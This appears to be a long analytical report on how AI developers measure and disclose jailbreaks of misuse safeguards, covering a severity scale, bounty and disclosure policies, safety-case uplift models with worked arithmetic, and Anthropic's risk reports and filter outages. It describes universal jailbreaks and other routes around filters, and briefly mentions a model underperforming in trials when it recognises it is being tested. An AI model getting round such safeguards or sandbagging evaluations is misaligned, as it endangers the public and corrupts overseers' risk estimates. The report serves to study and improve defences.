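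The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise if the formula underestimates the danger. They might do so if the jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if the developer has no quick way to fix it, or if an attacker could combine it with other known weaknesses.

The table applies the scale to the Amazon finding and to an imagined universal jailbreak. The jailbreak is a short prompt posted online that makes a leading model write working attacks on many kinds of well-defended systems.

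| Question | Amazon finding | Imagined universal jailbreak |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | None, if weaker models could do the same | Full: does work that would challenge experts |
| Breadth | Some: worked on several flaws | Full: works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Depends on how much skilled prompting it took | Full: works on the first try |
| Discoverability | Low, if the finders kept it confidential | Full: anyone can copy it |
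| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

The Amazon finding's rating depends on the first row. If the technique gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from Haiku 4.5, scoring stops there. If it could also have uncovered harder flaws, the gain is above zero and its breadth counts too. The question to investigate is therefore how far the technique could have gone, and the scale can't settle that dispute.

Anthropic designed the scale just after losing access to its own flagship product over a finding it considered trivial, and the scale's first step gives that finding the lowest possible rating. Others therefore have reason to check the rules carefully. But the first step is sensible, because blocking something that every other model will do protects hardly anyone.

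It also means that a jailbreak's rating can change while the jailbreak stays the same. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw just before it became public in December 2021 would have been severe. One that does so now is CJS-0, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A confidential jailbreak can also become more serious, as soon as someone posts it.

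The scoring may be too generous to jailbreaks that are kept confidential. If the person who posted the imagined universal jailbreak had instead reported it privately, its discoverability score could drop to zero, which might lower the overall level. But the developer can't know whether anyone else has found it. The automated red-teaming results suggest that a search that takes people months may take a machine a day or two, so a technique that looks hard to discover may not stay hard to discover for long.

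Anthropic plans to use the ratings to decide how fast to respond. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastate a power grid, it promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. It has promised to notify the US government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards it builds so that officials can test them.

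### Making it safe to report a jailbreak

These plans only help if people who find jailbreaks report them. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, argue that researchers often have nowhere safe to report them. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper tried to report a universal jailbreak for a model from SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). The report included redacted evidence that the model had given clear instructions for building a chemical weapon. The company sent only an automated reply.

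Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google has argued that such programmes are unsuited to jailbreaks, which take long-term work across several fields to fix. It relies instead on feedback buttons in its products. The two researchers reply that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using only a few examples. They also tried the buttons and found no way to describe a technique or learn whether anyone had read the report.

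Developers that run a reporting programme usually require participants to sign a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's biology bounty forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. If a jailbreak also works on a competitor's model, the finder may not be free to warn that competitor. Researchers who refuse to sign can stay silent or publish the technique for anyone to use.

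Confidentiality is useful because a jailbreak that works on several models stays dangerous until every developer has fixed it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that researchers should keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. But they want researchers to be free to tell governments and other affected developers immediately, and to describe their findings in general terms once there is a fix or a deadline has passed.

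Anthropic already allows much of this for cyber jailbreaks. Under the programme it opened after the Fable suspension, anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, warn other companies, and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The programme pays nothing and doesn't cover biology. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure, since the government had suspended a model over a cyber jailbreak but not over a biological one. Another possible reason is that developers can patch software after a cyber jailbreak becomes public, but there is no equivalent fix for a published method that helps people make a pathogen. That would justify stricter secrecy about prompts and answers, but it doesn't explain why, once Anthropic has fixed a jailbreak, a researcher should need permission to say it existed.

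The developers also grade the reports themselves, often by rules they don't publish. They have an incentive to mark a jailbreak as minor, because a serious one is embarrassing and may help someone sue them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published grading rules and a right of appeal to an independent expert. For the longer term, they propose a clearing house that would receive and grade reports. It would alert every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a deadline for a fix. It would also pay people who find jailbreaks from a fund that the developers contribute to, and publish figures on how long each company takes to fix its models.

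Gleave's organisation tests models for several developers, so it could benefit from such a system. But software security has long worked this way. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center in the United States has taken reports of software flaws, coordinated repairs between companies and then published advisories, and no single company can suppress a finding indefinitely. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the same process.

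A clearing house would have given officials in the Fable case an assessment from someone other than Anthropic, whose product was at stake. It would not have prevented every problem, since a government can still act before the grading is finished. FLARE-AI can't yet provide such an assessment on its own, because developers are free to ignore the reports it sends them.

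## How can test results be turned into an estimate of risk?

Attack success rates, hours needed to find a jailbreak and severity scores measure how well safeguards work. Risk also depends on how many people attempt an attack, how long they keep trying and how much harm a success would do. Developers are supposed to use a safety case to connect these measurements to risk.

Safety cases come from older industries. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted them in 1965, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan recount in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), and they have since spread to aerospace, cars and healthcare. A safety case starts with a broad claim, such as that a plant is safe to run, divides it into smaller claims and backs each with argument and evidence. A reader who doubts the conclusion can then look for the claim that fails.

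Shah and colleagues describe two kinds of safety case for misuse, one based on the model's inability to do serious harm and the other on red-teaming. The first is much simpler, because the developer doesn't need to know how many attackers there are or how good its filters are. But developers can't use it for models they already treat as dangerous, so those models need the second kind.

Shah and colleagues suggest that red-teamers start from the draft argument. They pick an assumption it depends on, for example that a filter recognises questions about one stage of weapons work, and search for cases where the assumption fails. The developer then decides whether the argument still holds. Shah and colleagues lacked a well-developed way to turn such tests into a number that settles a release decision.

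A month later, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) proposed such a method in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The group, which included researchers from UK AISI, wrote a safety case for an imaginary developer.

### From red-teaming to hours

The developer's main claim is that its AI assistant doesn't add more expected harm than a set limit, such as a number of deaths per year. The developer first has to choose that limit, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have not done in their frameworks. The attackers in the example are novices with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. Only someone who works on an attack for more than two weeks counts as making an attempt.

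Experts write a set of harmful requests that someone trying to cause harm would plausibly need answered. Red-teamers try to get the model to answer them, in any order and with any wording. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means the answer is as helpful as one from the same model without safeguards. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards.

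Red-teamers who kept losing their accounts to bans would have less time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer leaves their accounts open, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds a time penalty to their score. To set the penalty, a second team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. The developer then combines all the red-teamers' results into one curve and extends it beyond the range of the test.

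### The uplift model

The next step is to convert time into harm. Clymer and colleagues compare the world without the assistant to the world with the guarded assistant. In either world, the risk is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the average damage from a success. The function f(t) describes how much time attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance of success for someone who spends time t. The integral is therefore the average chance of success across all attackers, from those who quit after a few weeks to those who continue for a year. The uplift is the difference between the two worlds:

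U = R_guarded − R_none

Safeguards enter the calculation as a delay:

p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q)

Without safeguards, an attacker who makes Q requests a day needs r/Q days to make r requests. The developer uses red-teaming results to estimate E(r), the extra time needed to get r answers past the safeguards. The attacker then reaches the same chance of success as without safeguards, but E(r) later.

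Suppose an attacker needs 100 answers and asks for five a day, which takes 20 days. If getting those answers past the safeguards adds 40 days, the project takes 60. Attackers who keep going are still as likely to succeed, but some will give up first. If half of all attackers would work for at least 20 days and only a tenth would work for at least 60, the safeguards cut the number who get all 100 answers by 80%.

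| Input | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- |
| Attempts per year, damage per success, time attackers will spend, chance of success without AI | Experts' judgement |
| Chance of success with an unguarded model, requests per day | Experts' judgement, informed by capability tests |
| Time needed to evade safeguards | Red-teaming |

Only one of the seven inputs comes from testing the safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions. They say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them conservative, so that any error overstates the risk. They assume that nobody succeeds in under two weeks, that a fixed number of attempts is spread evenly over the year, and that attempts are independent. They also assume that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attack takes. Finally, they assume that attackers make the same requests, in the same order, as they would with an unguarded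 model, and that attackers want a fixed number of answers a day and gain nothing from more.

A capable model might prompt attacks by people who would not otherwise have tried, or help attackers make a more harmful weapon. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general formula in which AI can change the number of attempts, the chance of success and the harm from each success.

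The assumption about requests can also make safeguards look better than they are. If E(r) is very large, p_guarded can fall below p_none, the chance of success without any AI. The uplift is then negative, which implies that the assistant reduces risk by wasting attackers' time. Real attackers would probably stop using it and continue without it, so a careful developer would use p_none as the minimum value for p_guarded.

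### A worked example

The main difficulty is easier to see if the time curves are replaced by one number, the share of attackers who get past the safeguards. Take some invented figures. There are five serious attempts a year, an unguarded model raises each attempt's chance of success by 0.1 percentage points, and a success kills a million people. Without safeguards, the model adds

5 × 0.001 × 1,000,000 = 5,000 expected deaths a year

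Suppose the developer has set a limit of 500.

| Share of attackers who get past the safeguards | Expected deaths a year | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 250 | Below the limit |
| 10% | 500 | At the limit |
| 25% | 1,250 | Above the limit |

The verdict depends on whether the share is above or below 10%, and probably no one can currently tell 5% from 25%. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, while UK AISI's experts found one within hours.

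The other inputs matter just as much, because the formula multiplies them together. The highest acceptable share falls from 10% to 5% if there are ten attempts a year instead of five, and to 2.5% if there are twenty.

Suppose each of the four inputs could be three times too high or too low. If all the errors went the same way, the true figure could be anything from about 3 to about 20,000 deaths, instead of the estimated 250. That is unlikely, since some errors will probably cancel. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) recommends asking experts for a range as well as a most likely value. A computer then draws values from these ranges thousands of times and calculates the risk each time. If the errors are independent, and a factor of three either way is each input's 90% range on a logarithmic scale, the combined range is a factor of 3^√4,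 or nine, either way. That gives about 28 to 2,250 deaths, a range that still includes the limit.

If a developer instead chose pessimistic values for all four inputs, each three times worse, the estimate would be 81 times higher and almost any useful model would fail. Clymer and colleagues worry that evaluations this conservative would amount to "crying wolf".

The formula can also account for measures outside the model. UK AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* mentions protecting critical infrastructure against cyberattacks as an alternative to relying on safeguards. This protection would lower the chance that an attack succeeds. Earlier detection of outbreaks could reduce deaths from a biological attack.

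### Updating the estimate after release

A risk estimate made before release can quickly go out of date, because many more people start looking for jailbreaks once the model is released. Clymer and colleagues describe an imaginary developer that follows three policies. It doesn't release a model whose estimated risk is above the limit. It keeps red-teaming after release, and lets red-teamers search the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, as an attacker would. If the estimate is heading above the limit, it improves the safeguards within a month or, in an extreme case, restricts access.

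To check whether responding within a month is fast enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak appearing while attackers were at different stages of their projects. After it appeared, all the attackers progressed as fast as they would with an unguarded model. In the simulation, risk took three months to cross the limit, so the developer had time to respond.

The result depends on attacks being slow, so it gives little reassurance about cyberattacks. The criminals linked to ShinyHunters took over a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Clymer and colleagues leave fast-moving threats as an open question.

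The developer also has to notice the problem. In the example, the claim that the safeguards will stay in place rests on the developer's own procedures and a judgement that no outsider is likely to have both the motive and the ability to remove them. But Anthropic's own mistake left its biology filters off on its contractor platforms for eleven months. A real safety case would need evidence that the filters are running everywhere they should be, perhaps from test requests that the developer sends through every platform each day. More reassuringly, Anthropic's suspension of Fable 5 in June showed that a developer can withdraw a model almost at once.

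### Are red-teamers good stand-ins for attackers?

Clymer and colleagues try to make their red team stronger than the attackers it represents. They would hire people with a record of evading safeguards, pay bonuses for success and drop those who do much worse than the rest. Nobody on the team should own shares in the developer, because shareholders may gain if the model passes. They would also let red-teamers tackle the easiest requests first, whereas a real attacker needs particular answers at particular times. Shah and colleagues would go further by telling red-teamers exactly how the safeguards work, or by making the filters less strict during the test.

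Red-teamers who know the subject can also have an advantage, because they can tell when a jailbroken model has given a wrong answer that a novice might waste weeks on. Clymer and colleagues consider penalising wrong submissions to account for this lost time. In their main example they apply no penalty and let red-teamers resubmit every five minutes, which makes the safeguards look weaker and the risk estimate more cautious.

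Other differences favour real attackers. Red-teamers can't legally use stolen accounts, so experts have to guess how much time those would save. There are also far fewer red-teamers than people who might try to jailbreak a popular model.

A more serious problem is that the safety case claims only that red-teamers are more competent than novice attackers on average. A novice can use a jailbreak that a much more skilled stranger posts online, so the red team needs to match the most skilled person who might share one. That person may now have an automated system like the one that outperformed Anthropic's bounty participants.

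A high price for jailbreaks doesn't rule out novices. Timm and colleagues gave $14,000 as a lower limit for the best-protected models, and the novice Clymer and colleagues describe may have twice that much to spend. The $14,000 figure assumes a ready-made toolkit, however.

Anterola and colleagues point out that a model may underperform in an uplift trial if it recognises that it is being tested. The developer would then underestimate what an unguarded model can do, and every later figure in the risk estimate would be too low.

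### How many attackers, and how persistent?

Testing can't show how many people want to carry out an attack. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI get this number from a structured survey in which experts make estimates, compare them and revise them. Suitable experts are scarce, and the companion study on cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), used human experts to estimate AI's effect in only one of its risk models. For the others, it used language models to simulate the experts. Simulated experts may all share the blind spots of one language model, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among people.

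Anterola and colleagues show how much a risk estimate depends on guesses. They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They calculate that giving the public API access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year. To bring the added cost below $1 billion, safeguards would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of the public level.

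They rightly call their inputs illustrative. They count no benefit to defenders, and nearly three-quarters of the extra damage comes from everyday crime such as phishing. The $1 billion limit comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, not a year's total. Working backwards like this is still useful, because a developer that can't estimate the risk with any confidence can at least calculate how good its safeguards would have to be, then look for evidence that they are that good.

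How long attackers will keep trying may be even harder to estimate than how many there are. Developers can see how often blocked users try again and for how long, but most of those users are harmless, and the attackers who matter most may never trigger a block.

### Do the parts fail together?

Clymer and colleagues test the model's refusals and its filters together, so they don't have to make the common mistake of assuming that the layers fail independently. If one trick gets past both, how long the red-teamers take will reflect it. Shah and colleagues recommend combining detection methods because the methods' failures are "somewhat decorrelated", but note that the research they review hasn't quantified the benefit.

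Bans are more of a problem because a different team measures how long it takes to replace an account. Someone who is good at jailbreaking may also be good at getting new accounts, in which case adding the average delay would overstate how much bans slow the most capable attackers.

The argument itself can fail in the same way. The example safety case has eleven claims at its lowest level. If the developer is 95% sure of each, and their errors are independent, the chance that all eleven are true is

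0.95¹¹ ≈ 57%

To be 95% sure that all the claims are true, the developer would have to be about 99.5% sure of each one. The true figure could be higher than 57%, since the same good or bad judgement may lie behind several claims. One false claim doesn't necessarily put the risk above the limit, because other parts of the argument may be conservative enough to compensate. Murray and colleagues note that simple ways of combining claims often rely on doubtful assumptions of independence.

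A biological attacker has to complete several stages. The overall chance of success is the product of each stage's probability, given success in the earlier ones. An AI that raises the chance of planning an attack correctly from 50% to 100% therefore only doubles the overall chance, and can't raise it further at that stage. This is a reason for some optimism while the laboratory stages remain hard. But Anterola and colleagues expect AI design tools and laboratory automation to weaken the physical barriers. They also warn that some stages have alternative routes. An attacker who tries two independent routes, each with a 10% chance of working, has a 19% chance of getting through the stage.

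### Checking estimates of things that have never happened

In the worked example, a model without safeguards causes one extra catastrophe every 200 years on average. If 25% of attackers get past the safeguards, this becomes one every 800 years, and if 5% do, one every 4,000 years. The chance of getting through ten years without an extra catastrophe is about 95% with no safeguards, 98.8% with the weaker ones and 99.8% with the stronger ones. A decade without an extra catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence about which of the three rates is correct. By the rule of three, it would take about 2,400 years without one to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one every 800 years.

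Aviation has even stricter limits. Murray and colleagues cite the US rule that failures preventing safe flight and landing must happen less than once in a billion flight hours, which is about 114,000 years of continuous flying by one aircraft. Engineers can estimate such rare failures because they can test parts separately and thousands of similar aircraft produce data every day. Past data is less useful for estimating AI risk, because attackers adapt to safeguards and developers replace their models every few months.

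Anterola and colleagues found that risk estimates are much harder to check in biology than in cybersecurity. Researchers can use breach reports and simulated networks to catch a bad estimate of cyber risk. Sophisticated biological attacks have practically never happened in modern times, so estimates of their number, success rate and resulting deaths are structured expert opinion that cannot be tested against past attacks.

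Trials with volunteers don't establish how much a model raises the risk of a biological attack. According to Anterola and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores in one of Anthropic's biology trials by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, while experts judged the later Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful. The trials were small and had no published margins of error, so these differences may be due to chance. Anterola and colleagues declined to propose a numerical limit for biology. They first want expert estimates for each stage of an attack, and a test of the whole process that several companies use. A European consortium led by FAR.AI is working on some of this.

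An average can also hide the worst outcomes. Suppose that 99% of successful attacks would kill 10,000 people and 1% would kill 99 million. The average is about a million deaths per successful attack, the same as if each one killed a million people, but many people would consider the first situation worse. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* raises this issue for cyberattacks and notes that decision-makers may prefer to know the probability that harm exceeds a given amount.

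Some of the risk model's inputs are easier to check than its final estimate. A developer can predict how long the next red team will need to get past the safeguards, or how many jailbreaks its bounty program will find in three months, and then publish how far off the predictions were. If they are often wrong, there is little reason to trust the developer's estimate of deaths.

### An objection from safety engineering

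Feakins and colleagues, who study safety assurance at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method behind it. They mainly criticize an earlier general framework that Clymer co-wrote, similar proposals and UK AISI's templates, but much of their criticism also applies to the misuse example.

They argue that a safety case should cover a system's whole life. An aircraft is safe because of the decisions engineers make from the first design onwards, and test flights are only part of the evidence. AI developers tend to start their safety cases with a finished model and argue that it is safe to release because testers couldn't find anything seriously wrong. The misuse example covers the period after release better, because it includes continuous red-teaming and a response plan. But it takes the model's dangerous ability as given and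 leaves out whether the developer should have excluded some data from training.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise a UK AISI template for attaching evidence directly to a claim without arguing why the evidence is good enough. Clymer and colleagues do this too, giving only "expert assessment" as evidence for several claims, including that the uplift model's inputs are conservative. A real developer would have to explain who the experts were, how far they disagreed and why anyone should believe them.

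Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for documents that only justify a decision someone has already made. The uplift model makes it easy to produce such documents, because a developer that wants to release a model can choose an expert who thinks 5% of attackers will get through over one who thinks 25% will.

British safety regulation also requires companies to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", which means until the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The worked example has no such requirement, so a developer at 250 expected deaths can stop because it is below its limit of 500. Under the British principle, it would also have to consider whether another safeguard could cut the figure to 100 at a reasonable cost.

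Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their uplift model is a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs, but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. Murray and colleagues make a similar argument for using numbers. If a developer predicts that AI will increase damage tenfold, others can check that later, but a prediction that AI will increase damage "significantly" is very hard to prove wrong.

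This is a good reason to write the model down, but a much weaker reason to rely on its answer. A developer that calls its risk acceptable without a model has still guessed how many attackers there are, and nobody else can see the guess. Two people who disagree about the risk can use the worked example to find that they disagree about whether more than 10% of attackers get through, and then look for a test that would help settle it. To guard against inputs chosen to give a convenient answer, a developer could publish its risk limit and input ranges before red-teaming starts, and let outsiders choose the inputs it can't measure.

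The two sides don't disagree much. Feakins and colleagues say AI researchers' tests could be an important part of a proper safety case, and they doubt that many quantitative methods from older industries will work on AI.

### GovAI's proposed standard

Even a good risk model is of limited use to outsiders if each company measures the inputs differently. The first two of GovAI's seven recommendations for evaluating safeguards against biological misuse concern reporting. Developers would publish their results on shared benchmarks, with separate figures for each category of biological risk and for false positives. They would also report in a standard way how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how capable the AI model remains when they do.

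Companies' scores on a shared benchmark aren't comparable if they test different setups, such as one model with its filters on and another with its filters off. A working group on comparing biological evaluations at NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, treats each result as describing one complete configuration, including the system prompt, tools and safeguards, under one specified test procedure (NTI, 2026).

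GovAI recommends judging safeguards separately for each major way of offering a model. Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, for example, would each need their own assessment. Anterola and colleagues account for differences in access by multiplying the expected harm by a factor that is 1 for public API access, below 1 for restricted access and possibly above 1 for open weights.

Judging each version of a model separately is also a problem, because the risks add up. If the public version adds 250 expected deaths a year and the trusted-access version adds 300, each is below a limit of 500, but the total of 550 is above it. A developer would have to divide one limit among all its versions.

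GovAI also wants developers to specify how safeguards will get stronger as a model's uplift grows within a capability tier. In the worked example, if the rise in attackers' chance of success doubles from 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points, the highest acceptable share of attackers who get through falls from 10% to 5%. If the model is still in the same tier, a framework that changes its requirements only at the next threshold would not call for stronger safeguards. GovAI recommends that developers also report how they reassess their safeguards after new findings, give vetted researchers trusted access, and supervise those researchers more closely where the model's own restrictions are looser.

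The most ambitious idea is to combine test results from all of a system's safeguards into a "safeguard level", which would help people judge which kinds of attacker the system can withstand. One level might be adequate against an amateur working alone but not against a well-funded team. GovAI says current evaluations mostly test the safeguards on the model itself and miss other parts of the system, such as access controls and monitoring after release.

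This avoids some of the hardest guesses in the uplift model, because assigning a level requires knowing who could get through but not how many people will try. Someone still has to decide which attackers the model must withstand, and that depends on how much damage each could do with it. A combined level could also hide careless vetting if strong filters and monitoring raised the score, even though one weakness may be all an attacker needs. GovAI describes the framework as preliminary.

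## Has any developer shown that its safeguards keep risk low?

Anthropic has come closest. In its February 2026 Risk Report, it made a full argument about existing chemical and biological weapons, starting from what an attacker would need, and judged its models' contribution to catastrophic risk "very low but not negligible". By August it had raised the February verdict to "low", after discovering that its biology filters had been off the whole time on some of its own platforms.

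Anthropic's February verdict covered both the risk its own models add to everyone else's and the risk from the whole industry if every developer had similar models and practices. The industry-wide claim is bolder because it can't rely on attackers being able to get the same help elsewhere.

### The February argument

Anthropic argued that even full access to its weaker models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, would give an attacker little help. In the two-day planning trial, people with Sonnet 4 scored 42%, about midway between the internet-only group and those with Opus 4.

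For its stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's argument that risk is low depends on safeguards. Anthropic hadn't repeated the planning trial with Opus 4.6, so its best measure of what an attacker would gain by getting past the filters came from a model released nine months earlier. Anthropic acknowledged "significant uncertainty" about the real danger. Experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters, and Anthropic can only test its models on stand-ins for the dangerous tasks.

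| Step in the argument | Support |
| --- | --- |
| A non-expert needs dozens of answers over weeks or months | Judgement, after consulting experts |
| So the main danger is a universal jailbreak that keeps the model's answers accurate | Follows if the first step is right |
| Such jailbreaks are rarely public | Nine months of searching, which found none |
| Other routes to the same help are unlikely to work | Mostly judgement, with some evidence from the bug bounty |
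| The filters run wherever people can reach the model | Regular tests on three platforms |

The first step matters most, and Anthropic presents it as an expectation rather than a finding. It admitted that a non-expert might get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out without further help. This worried it less because it thought someone with months to spend would be far more likely to benefit from continuing help. That may be true, but short use could still be dangerous even if long use is more so.

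The planning trial is some evidence that it could be, since Opus 4 greatly improved people's plans within two days. In August, Anthropic added that the models' poor strategic judgement limits what anyone can get from a single conversation. Thezvi replies that this hardly matters to an attacker who lacks only one piece of technical knowledge.

### How often would a jailbreak be available?

In May 2025, Anthropic predicted that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be public on at most 10–20% of days. It counted a jailbreak as public if people could easily find it by searching the internet for terms like "jailbreak".

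Nine months later, Anthropic knew of none. The firms it pays to watch criminal markets hadn't found any in private spaces either, though Anthropic conceded that they might not have got into the right spaces.

This is the best evidence in the argument, but its strength depends on how long a public jailbreak would last before Anthropic fixed it. If jailbreaks become public at random times, then by the rule of three, seeing none in nine months rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above three in nine months, or four a year. At four a year, jailbreaks that each lasted two weeks would be public on 56 days a year, or about one day in seven, which is no better than Anthropic's original prediction. If each lasted one day, the figure would be about one day in 90.

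In February, Anthropic did not report how long it took to fix jailbreaks. It said that the ones it had learned of privately "took longer to remediate than we had hoped", and it was still fixing the most recent one. Since nobody had published these jailbreaks, the delay may have done no harm, but it suggests that a public jailbreak could also have gone unfixed for a while.

An average of one day in ten also leaves out how the days are spread over the year. A jailbreak could be public for a day at a time, about every ten days, or for five weeks straight and then not again that year. An amateur who needs weeks of steady help would get it only in the second case.

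Anthropic considered seven other ways someone could get persistent help from the model. They include finding a jailbreak on their own, buying one, abusing a trusted user's exemption, stealing the model's weights, and piecing together answers to innocent-looking questions. Anthropic removed one of the seven from the public version.

Anthropic argues mostly that a lot would have to go right for the attacker. To buy a jailbreak, for example, they would need a seller whose other customers also kept quiet and passed up Anthropic's $45,000 bounty. Anthropic calls this unlikely, which seems fair. But it gives no probability for any of the seven routes, so a reader can't estimate the total risk. If each route had a 2% chance of working, independently of the others, the chance that at least one worked would be 13%.

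### Eleven months with the filters off

Anthropic checked that its filters were running by regularly sending identical test prompts through Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service, and confirmed that all three blocked the same content. These tests didn't cover the contractor platforms, where the filters were off from May 2025 to April 2026. In August, Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", according to The Next Web.

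This was a serious failure by Anthropic's own standard. In a footnote to the February report, Anthropic said that if its output filters went down and harmful questions got answered, it would treat that period as worse than one when a universal jailbreak was available. It expected such outages to be rare, but the filters had already been off on the contractor platforms for nine months when it published the footnote.

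Far fewer people could use the gap than could use a public jailbreak. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. But The Next Web cites an August footnote in which Anthropic says an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

The later search of the transcripts found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

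It is probably right, because few people want to build such weapons, and fewer still would take a job rating chatbot answers to do it. But the review is weakest for red-teamers, whose job of asking dangerous questions would have given an attacker the best cover. Anthropic thought an attacker could have been hired as one, yet staff read only a random 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts that the search had flagged. Even if all 30 were harmless, about three dozen of the rest could still be harmful. The point about short conversations is also less reassuring than it sounds, because it relies on the same untested assumption as the February argument.

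In the API-key incident, contractors got unfiltered access to Mythos Preview, which is much more capable than Opus 4.6, the strongest model in the February report. Nobody took the model's weights or reached customer data. Thezvi thinks it's unlikely that anyone used the access for weapons work, and worries more that someone used it to copy the model's abilities.

Neither failure would have shown up in a test of how well the filters resist jailbreaks. Suppose that a share c of attackers can reach the model only through filtered routes, and that a share m of those attackers get past the filter. The share of all attackers who get through is

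c × m + (1 − c)

If 1% of attackers get past the filter and another 1% reach an unfiltered platform, about 2% get through. Making the filter ten times better reduces the total to about 1.1%. Nearly all the remaining successful attackers use the unfiltered platform, so improving the filter further would barely lower the total. The unfiltered platform's share of traffic is also a poor guide to the danger, because attackers will look for it, and even a tiny platform could attract a large share of them.

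Anthropic has had other controls fail unnoticed. Thezvi quotes an admission in the August report that filters meant to keep certain experimental transcripts out of Claude's training data had been misconfigured for several generations of models. Those filters had nothing to do with weapons, but the failure was similar in that Anthropic believed a safeguard was working and had no routine test that would have shown otherwise.

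According to thezvi, Anthropic rated the biological risk in August as low but not negligible. The terms "very low", "low" and "medium" seem to have no strict definitions, so outsiders can't tell how far Anthropic moved its estimate when it revised February's verdict. The revision shows that the company was willing to correct itself in public. Thezvi, who had been sceptical of these reports, would have expected mistakes at least as bad, but not that Anthropic would disclose them all.

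### Weapons that don't exist yet

Anthropic was less confident about novel weapons. In February, it rated this risk "low", with substantial uncertainty, because it thought its models weren't capable enough to help much. It hadn't extended its filters to all the research such a project might involve. It also wasn't sure it could make the risk very low without holding back so much useful biology that society would be worse off.

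The evidence about the models' ability was mixed. In one trial, PhD-level experts had to work out how to reconstruct a difficult virus. Their results contained an average of 5.6 critical failures, well above the 1.8 that Anthropic required to rule out danger. But Opus 4.6 scored 0.60 on a test of creative biology where people with PhDs scored 0.14, and it exceeded the upper alarm threshold on three of six computational biology tasks. Experts who questioned it for two days found it useful for speeding up research but not consistently capable of original ideas.

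By June, Anthropic could no longer rely on its models being too weak to help threat actors, because it judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is very close to Anthropic's old threshold for novel weapons, which Mythos 5 would apparently have crossed. The new threshold is whether a model can stand in for scarce human experts, and Anthropic decided in August that none of its models had crossed it.

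The August report also covers an unreleased model called Model 2. The Next Web describes it as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and says it hasn't been through Anthropic's full set of pre-release tests. The public can't use it, so anyone misusing it would most likely have to steal it or be an Anthropic employee. Thezvi objects that the company's security still isn't meant to stop national governments.

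Anthropic did put some numbers on the threat in August. By thezvi's account, it gave each well-resourced group a 1% to 10% chance of attempting a novel weapon, and each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of success. It put the chance that someone would release a finished weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying the low figures together, and then the high ones, gives

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000

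0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1 in 500

for each group. The overall estimates that thezvi reports run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is what these figures would give for ten groups.

Thezvi thinks the inputs are too low. Anthropic itself cites credible evidence that secret weapons programmes are already operating, so it seems odd to treat an attempt as improbable. The top of the range is also 400 times the bottom. These are estimates of how likely a catastrophe is. To judge the safeguards, one would also need to know how much Claude would raise that likelihood without them, and how much of that increase they prevent.

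Anthropic's tests for novel weapons are falling behind as well. MCNAIR, an outside reviewer of the verdict on Mythos 5.1, knew of no automated test in this area that Anthropic had introduced since May 2026. It wants the company to develop new tests with third parties, run more trials with people and commission independent risk assessments.

### What other developers publish

The Next Web wrote in August that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards. But OpenAI did publish the share of dangerous test requests that GPT-5.6's filters caught, whereas Anthropic gave no miss rate when it loosened its biology filter in August.

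For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI also reported refusal rates, the results of outside testing and the embarrassing successes of its own automated search for jailbreaks.

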